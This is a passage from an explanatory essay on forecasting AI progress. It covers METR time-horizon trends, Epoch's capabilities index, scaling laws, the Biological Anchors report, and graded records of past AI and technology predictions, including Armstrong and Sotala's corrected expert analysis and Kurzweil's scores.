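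In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which it explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A term in the calculation had made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the dates in the table by one or two months. The mistake had also tended to lower the horizons of weak models, which made progress look slightly too fast.

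The same analysis shows how much the estimate can depend on a few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the whole set, but only about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of tasks where the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

Later measurements can help choose between the three doubling times. Starting from Opus 4.5, the best horizon should have reached 16 hours in April 2026 at the fastest rate, in June at the middle rate and in October at the slowest. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. This favours the fastest rate, but only weakly, because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

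In November 2026, METR reported that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

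### Benchmark scores and Epoch's index

Most AI tests, or benchmarks, give a percentage score, and extending a line through percentages can be seriously misleading. Suppose that a model's chance of answering a question depends on its ability minus the difficulty of the question, through the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses. If ability then rises in equal steps, the score goes up like this:

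2% → 5% → 12% → 27% → 50% → 73% → 88% → 95% → 98%

Raising a score from 2% to 5% takes as large an improvement in ability as raising it from 27% to 50%. If ability grew steadily, a forecaster looking at the raw scores would see almost no progress at first, then a sudden breakthrough, and then a slowdown.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says he made this mistake in his own forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%, and had treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

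Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that top scores leave no room to measure further progress. A two-year series is too short to estimate the trend well.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with both problems. It uses a statistical model to estimate how capable each AI model is and how difficult each benchmark is from the scores on all its benchmarks. Because the same AI models are tested on several benchmarks, the index can put an easy benchmark from 2023 and a hard one from 2026 on the same scale.

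In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score on this scale had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster rate would last or fall back, so he often forecast a rate in between. The faster rate continued, and his forecasts were too slow. Epoch's later figure of 14 points a year, from September 2026, suggests that the rate had changed little since.

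### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are trends that relate performance to training resources (computing power, data and model size) rather than to time, so they contain no dates.

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, the loss for that piece is 3 bits, and a probability of one in two would give 1 bit. The overall loss is an average over a large amount of text. As training computation C increases, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

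loss = floor + a / C^α

The floor is the loss that remains however large the model is, because no model can predict text perfectly. Experiments determine a and α. If α is 0.05, for example, using ten times as much computation reduces the loss above the floor by about 11%. Developers can fit the curve to small models and then predict the loss of a much larger one before they pay to train it. Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the informative inputs to forecasts.

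But the curve predicts only the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. A model could get much better at arithmetic with hardly any effect on the average, because so little of that text is arithmetic. The loss therefore does not show when a particular ability will appear.

On long tasks, a gradual improvement in the reliability of each step can look like a breakthrough. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a task of 20 independent steps 12% of the time, but if its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it will complete the task 82% of the time.

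Scaling laws for initial training also leave out much of the recent progress. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power when it answers.

To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster also needs to know how fast computing power will grow and how much of it the goal requires. Wright's law likewise gives no date without a forecast of production.

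### The Biological Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fill both gaps in 2020. Her report, known as Biological Anchors, estimated when people could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. No one knew the right number for a transformative system, so she took several guesses from biology. Some were based on the idea that a system as capable as a person might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. The lowest guess was roughly the computation one brain performs while a child grows up, and the highest was an estimate for the whole of evolution. She weighted the guesses and combined them into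 a probability distribution.

She then forecast how much effective computation would be available each year. This is the product of three quantities:

effective computation = money spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

Better algorithms count as extra computation because they let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Finally, Cotra calculated the probability that the available computation would exceed the requirement by each year, which gave a median date of about 2050.

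Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data from Epoch, using an analysis by John Crox. Her forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar were fairly close, so she more or less foresaw the huge growth in data centres. She did not account for companies also training each model for longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she assumed would improve by about 30% a year. It improved by about 200% a year, roughly tripling annually.

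Cotra's main source for this figure was a study of six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The 2019 model matched AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. This improvement of roughly 68% a year was already well below the later figure. She then chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark and could not do the same for a transformative system.

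According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold depending on the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for matching AlexNet, but the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

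The difference between algorithms improving by 30% a year and by 200% a year compounds over time. In Epoch's data, the computation used in training grew 3.6-fold a year. If this continued and algorithms improved by 30% a year, effective computation would take about 18 years to grow a trillion-fold. If algorithms improved by 200% a year, tripling in efficiency, it would take less than 12 years.

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten says that most current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

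It is too early to judge the forecast, though. The case against 2050 is that one of the forecast's inputs turned out wrong and that newer forecasts disagree with it, but those might also be wrong. No one has tested the biological guesses, which matter at least as much as the growth rates. According to Astral Codex Ten, they fit the progress AI seems to have made since 2020, but this is a subjective impression. If the true requirement is near the top of Cotra's range, faster algorithms might not bring the date forward much.

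### Series that level off or bend

Vanston, a technology forecasting consultant, says in *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results* (2003) that extrapolating a trend normally works when the forces behind it are well defined and fairly constant, but is of limited value when they are changing. One of his examples is online retail, which expanded rapidly in the 1990s as internet use grew, then contracted sharply when many of the companies failed to make the expected profits. Moore's law lasted longer, partly because chip makers used it to set their research goals.

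Growth in AI computing depends on spending, which cannot grow several-fold a year forever. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research.

Past data give little indication of which of these will happen. METR uses an exponential curve because it fits the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does. It doesn't use an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential one, and METR warns that small differences in the data would then give wildly different estimates of where the curve levels off.

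The trend could also bend upwards. A system that could do any task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. According to a researcher's note from METR (2026) on the limits of time horizons, there is little data on how fast this would happen. In one forecasting model, changing this assumption moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

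People who agree that progress sped up in 2024 can disagree about why, and so about what comes next. Around that time, developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, attributed the faster pace to rapid growth in spending on this method. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and spending on it could no longer grow so fast.

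There is some evidence that progress sped up again instead, at least at one company. METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast). METR attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

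This does not necessarily conflict with Epoch's steady 14 points a year, because Epoch tracks the best public models from all companies, while METR included models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate from Anthropic, without the newest internal models, was 1.7 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post, says that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate. Outsiders cannot check which reading is right, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

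### Measuring what is easy to measure

A trend can help forecast a goal only if the measurements are relevant to that goal. METR's original tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer could check. Developers can most easily use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks like these, so progress on them may be faster than on other tasks.

Horizons vary between kinds of work. According to METR's note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models are poor at seeing what is on it. Even for software, METR found that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

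Results from the open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update support the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Some critics think this makes the usual extrapolations badly wrong. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a post on Ramez Naam's website, compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It argues that the tasks AI systems can complete are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

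OpenAI's figures for lower success rates are more favourable. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, although METR had measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring. If the horizon on real work stays at a fifth of the benchmark horizon, the dates from METR's trend are too early by a little over two doublings, or about ten months at 131 days per doubling, and by more if the gap keeps growing.

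The table suggests that the gap may not be growing at every success rate. Agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019. These are OpenAI's own estimates for its staff's work, and they cover only those seven months.

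## The view that nobody's dates deserve much trust

Anyone who extends a trend has to choose what to measure, where the trend starts and what counts as the finish. Sceptics think these choices leave so much room for error that a date for a distant AI goal deserves little weight, whoever gives it. They cite earlier forecasts about AI and other technologies. Many of those forecasts missed badly, but some of the best-known accounts of failed forecasts are inaccurate.

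### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, had gathered them from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

Stuart Armstrong turned each of the 95 forecasts into a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took its midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. He had to guess what some phrases meant, such as "during this century", which could be a range or a deadline.

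Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common. When two dates are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. Many of the dates must therefore be badly wrong, although nobody yet knows which ones.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular sayings about AI predictions. One is the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side, so there is little sign of such a law.

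The other saying is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make the work seem important and late enough to protect the forecaster's reputation. This saying fit the predictions better, since 34 of the 95 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The mathematician I. J. Good is a clear example, in quotations that Muehlhauser collected. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected machines that could take over scientific research by 1978, 16 years away. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years away.

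Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. This is only weak evidence, because forecasters who keep saying "twenty years" will eventually be right if AI does arrive, and the similarity doesn't show when that will be.

Armstrong and Sotala also expected bad dates because AI might depend on new ideas as well as hard work. Project managers can often estimate how long familiar work will take. But mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from the nineteenth century, because nobody knows when the necessary insight will come. Some forecasters expected AI to arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. That assumes hard work is enough, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters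 often didn't defend this assumption.

### The mistake about experts

The main finding was that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. In the published analysis, 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. This suggested that AI researchers had no special knowledge of when AI would arrive.

The finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. It did have columns showing how each forecaster had reached the date, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument, and one of these was labelled "expert authority" (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). This label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions carried it, and Sotala agreed that someone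 must have taken it to mean that the forecaster was an expert.

An expert who gave reasons could therefore end up among the non-experts. This happened to Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, while the journalist Brad Darrach was grouped with the experts. Good and four others were in both groups because the collection included several predictions from each.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations:

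| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference does not show that any group is right. People who think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers might give early dates even if they had learned nothing about timing from their work.

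After the correction, forecasters still disagree widely, and their dates still cluster 10 to 25 years ahead, except among people outside AI and futurism. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), again rated expert judgement on AI dates as poor. It predates Grace's discovery of the error, but it also drew on close study of five famous predictions, including Dreyfus's.

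The collection is also less varied than it looks. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Starting the search with machine learning researchers might have turned up different dates.

### What early researchers predicted

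Muehlhauser's research partly supports the usual story that the founders of AI embarrassed themselves by promising human-level machines within a few years. He found that the field was very optimistic between 1956 and about 1973, but that some of the most famous examples are exaggerated.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." People often quote this as a prediction of human-level AI by 1980. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep doing work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind.

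In context, Simon was using the economist's idea of comparative advantage, by which people could keep the jobs where machines have the smallest lead over them, even if machines were capable of doing everything. He was not predicting that machines would do all work more cheaply than people, but his claim about what they could do was still badly wrong for 1980.

The most extreme date comes from Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* magazine. He quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Another researcher Darrach interviewed also complained of imaginary quotations. Darrach made plain mistakes too, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor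 could explore the Moon for months on its own.

Minsky did express optimism in print, writing in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". So the three-to-eight-year date should probably be dropped, but it is still fair to describe him as an optimist.

Others at the time were far less sure. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a period in which people and computers would think together before machines could do much on their own. He suggested it might last fifteen years, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Most early AI papers gave no dates. Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write about the subject, which would make the published record more optimistic than the field was.

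The best evidence on this is a survey from 1972, the earliest he knows of. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists, who worked in or near machine intelligence, when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Answer | Share | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

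About a quarter of the survey respondents were clearly wrong by 1992. If human-level machines had not arrived by 2022 either, about 60% gave dates that were too early. But the largest group chose the latest answer available, and their forecast may still prove right. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so we can't score their forecasts properly.

The search found only three dates for human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems, so it is misleading to count that boom as another failed prediction of human-level AI, as people do when they say the field has repeatedly promised it.

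### How other technology forecasts have scored

Dated AI forecasts are too few, and come from too few kinds of people, to show how well experts predict technology. Four studies of other forecasts have larger samples.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's grades for that list. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) grades about 300 forecasts from many sources. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), by their colleague Mullins, applies a similar method to forecasts of ten years or more, including some about population and the economy. *Long-Term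 Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines what people writing between 1991 and 2000 expected armies to have by 2020.

| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | Eight judges gave it an average rating of "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event came close to the forecast date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
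| Mullins | 435 long-range forecasts | The event came close to the forecast date | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | Army scientists judged that it existed by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

The gap between 14% and 76% comes mostly from different definitions of success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as close if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. If someone in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, and counted a technology if any country had tested it successfully, put it on sale or used it experimentally. They had also removed forecasts too vague to grade, and rewritten statements that something was possible as statements that it would happen.

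Fye and colleagues found the same difference in their data. Experts had the best record of naming events that eventually happened, while methods based on measured data were best at predicting when. This supports a narrower scepticism, in which experts may deserve some trust about what is coming but less about the year.

Mullins also found that forecasts from measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, and forecasts from expert opinion 17%. She calculated that a random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time. Experts scored slightly below that, though the difference was small enough to be chance, so her conclusion that every method beat guessing does not follow for experts.

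The low score is also weak evidence about experts in general, because nearly all of those forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. Some of its wording was very odd. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942.

Kahn and Wiener's record shows a different problem, overconfidence. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser (2017) concluded that they probably didn't mean something weaker, because they gave a separate list of less likely innovations with odds of up to about 83%. If they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

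Their best forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

### The grades for Ray Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions about computing than almost anyone, and he bases them on exponential trends. In 1999 he published a list of predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong divided the list into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them from "true" to "false".

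| Graders | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in a later exercise | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own count was far higher. He claimed that 102 of 108 predictions were correct (94%) in one version and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 received worse grades than those for 2009, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, and the graders marked more than half of them simply false. He had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room.

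Even honest graders can disagree about how many predictions there are. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts this as one prediction records a miss, while a grader who counts it as two also records a very easy hit. A list that repeats the same idea in ten forms will also look very good or very bad, depending on whether the idea was right.

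Kurzweil had a commercial interest in a good score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he helped found Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies. But the volunteers who graded his predictions may also have been biased. Some commenters on the results suspected that volunteers who did not follow technology closely would mark a prediction false because they had never heard of the product.

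Armstrong judged that even 30% was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The judgment about his self-assessment has better support than the one about his forecasting, because nobody had asked other people in 1999 to make predictions on the same questions. It isn't clear what an ordinary, well-informed person would have scored.

### Why the records are hard to learn from

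This lack of a comparison affects all the studies, as do the vague wording and missing probabilities that Open Philanthropy found in most long-range forecasts. Some other problems would have remained even with better wording.

A grader needs to know what really happened, which can be hard to find out. One forecast from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but two later sources gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Mullins could verify only 435 of her 761 usable forecasts.

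The scoring rule can also produce strange results. Open Philanthropy, which paid for Mullins's study, complained that the rule treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990, and the real figure was 58.5%. Most people would call that close, but the study counted it as a failure because the figure had already passed 55% in 1985.

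The 30% rule also allows a wider margin for longer forecasts, three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. Mullins found about the same success rate at every distance, between 33% and 37%, but this does not mean people can date events thirty years away as precisely as those ten years away.

None of the four studies randomly assigned forecasters to methods, so trend forecasts may have done better because the method is better or because people use it for things that change steadily. A list of graded forecasts also leaves out everything nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti considered this the most serious limitation of their study, since failing to predict a weapon can hurt an army as much as predicting one that never arrives.

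The most carefully designed evidence comes from politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on questions with fixed answers, and later wrote that forecasters in these fields could predict nothing ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". His published scores are less dramatic, partly because few of the ten-year questions had come due. Open Philanthropy reproduces them, and they are easier to compare after conversion to percentages:

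| Forecasters | Questions | Average gap between stated chance and actual frequency | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts | Mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts | 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts | Mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

Accuracy fell only slightly for forecasts further into the future, but it was low to begin with. The political experts were hardly better than non-experts, and on the longer-range questions they were no better at all. Armstrong and Sotala's claim that AI experts predict no better than non-experts rested on an error, but something very similar seems true of political experts.

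### A base rate instead of a date

People who distrust dates still need some idea of how likely AI is in the next few years. They can use a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. They then don't have to judge how impressive the latest system is.

An event that has never happened has a past frequency of zero, but that does not make it impossible. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace deals with this. It works as follows:

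1. Assume that success has the same unknown chance, p, in every year.
2. Before the first year, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
3. Use the years without success to rule out high values. If p were 10%, for example, seventy failures in a row would happen only about once in 1,600 times.
4. Average the chance of success over the values of p that remain, giving more weight to those that fit the failures best.

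After n years without success, this gives a simple formula:

chance of success in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If seventy years have passed without human-level AI, the chance of it arriving in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. The chance does not reach 50% until 2097.

The second step is the weak point. In 1956 there were no failures to count, so the same formula would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is more optimistic than even Simon was.

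Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a refinement in 2021 that addresses this. He replaced Laplace's starting assumption with a much lower chance of success in the first year, which he based on how often comparable research efforts had succeeded. If b is one divided by that first-year chance, the formula becomes:

chance of success in the next m years = m / (n + m + b − 1)

The starting assumption makes a large difference, as these illustrative values show:

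| Chance in the first year | First ten years, from 1956 | Next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.9% |

With a low starting chance, seventy years of failure change the answer much less, because nobody should have expected success in that time anyway.

Davidson also questioned whether each year should count as one attempt. Only a handful of people worked on AI in 1956, so a year of work then was a much smaller attempt than a year of work today. He therefore also tried measuring attempts by research effort and by computing power. If the next ten years contain as much research as the past seventy, they count as seventy more attempts instead of ten. With a first-attempt chance of 1 in 100, the probability of success in that decade then rises from 6% to 29%. However, someone has to forecast how much research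 there will be, which brings back some of the judgement that the base rate was meant to avoid.

Critics object that the method leaves out present evidence, because it uses only the fact that the event hasn't happened. It gives the same answer whether the best machine can barely play checkers or can do weeks of skilled work. When the method counts in years, each year without success makes success look less likely, even if that year brought progress.

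Computer chess shows how badly Laplace's rule can mislead. By the start of 1997, forty years had passed since Simon's prediction without a computer becoming world champion. The rule would have given a 1 in 42 chance of it happening that year, although Deep Blue had already played one match against Kasparov and was about to win the second.

The first step assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That may suit a search where each attempt is independent of the last, but it suits a cumulative project much less well, because people can often see that they are getting closer. Davidson presented his figures as a starting point that forecasters should adjust for other evidence, and if they are read that way, this objection is much weaker. But a forecaster then has to decide how much to adjust them, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

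### Imperfect but still informative

Some people accept most of this record and still think dates are worth having. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts agreed that individual predictions are often wrong by decades, as the disagreement among them shows, but argued that the combined spread of dates could still be useful. A well-informed group in which half the members expect something within thirty years is different from one in which nobody does, even if no member can be trusted with a particular year.

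AI Impacts also thought the common claim that experts predict badly was too broad, since physicists predicted the Higgs boson and chemists can predict the results of reactions. It concluded that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds, "though still potentially fairly informative".

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy made a similar case in his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He looked at how predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had turned out. Their records varied widely, but he did not think they showed that forecasting decades ahead was hopeless. Three famous writers are a small sample, and their records, like Kurzweil's, are hard to judge without a comparison.

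Forecasts about information technology have done better than others, which is a stronger point for this side. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communication and command scored 87%, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and robots, but could not explain it from their data.

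Albright suggested that by 1967 computing already had long, steady trends in cost and capability that people could extend. That would support dates for specific AI abilities that have a good data series behind them. It helps less with human-level AI, because no one has a data series that ends at that goal.

A reader can try to correct dates that are informative but biased. AI Impacts expected AI dates to be too early, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and to publish predictions. It estimated that choosing forecasters from an optimistic group makes the median date about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary statements instead of surveys makes it less than a decade earlier. But moving the dates later helps only if they really are too early. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that, in technology forecasts generally, events came sooner than predicted about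 as often as they came later.

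## The view that recent forecasts have mostly been too late

Recent AI forecasts have erred more consistently in one direction than those older technology forecasts. In October 2026 Todd compared predictions from the previous eighteen months with what had happened, and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though he thought only by a little.

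People who hold this view accept that an early success can mislead, as Bar-Hillel warned, but they think dismissing breakthroughs has lately been the more common mistake. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says people easily forget that dismissing language models was normal when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that an international panel similarly concluded that, even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that safety measures fall behind when capabilities arrive sooner than experts expect.

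These are general impressions, and people may remember the doubters better than the enthusiasts. Forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, with a number and a date, are better evidence.

### Two forecasts about mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest with cash prizes. Contestants predicted the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the following years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7% on it. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. That month, Google announced a model called Minerva that scored about 50%.

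In percentage points, the score rose about seven times as much as the contestants had expected. On the S-shaped curve that relates ability to scores, models improved nearly four times as much as forecast. But progress was slower than the contestants had predicted on a test of whether image-recognition models could withstand deliberate tampering with the images.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The median date was 2030 among the specialists and 2035 among the superforecasters. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

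The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their Brier scores on the question would be 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. One question can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve. But the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, did worse here than the specialists.

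### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, started a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute asks AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters for predictions, and asks the public many of the same questions.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from programming-contest problems, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best model scored 53% at the end of 2025. Most of the panel forecast lower scores than he did on both tests, so the typical member missed by more.

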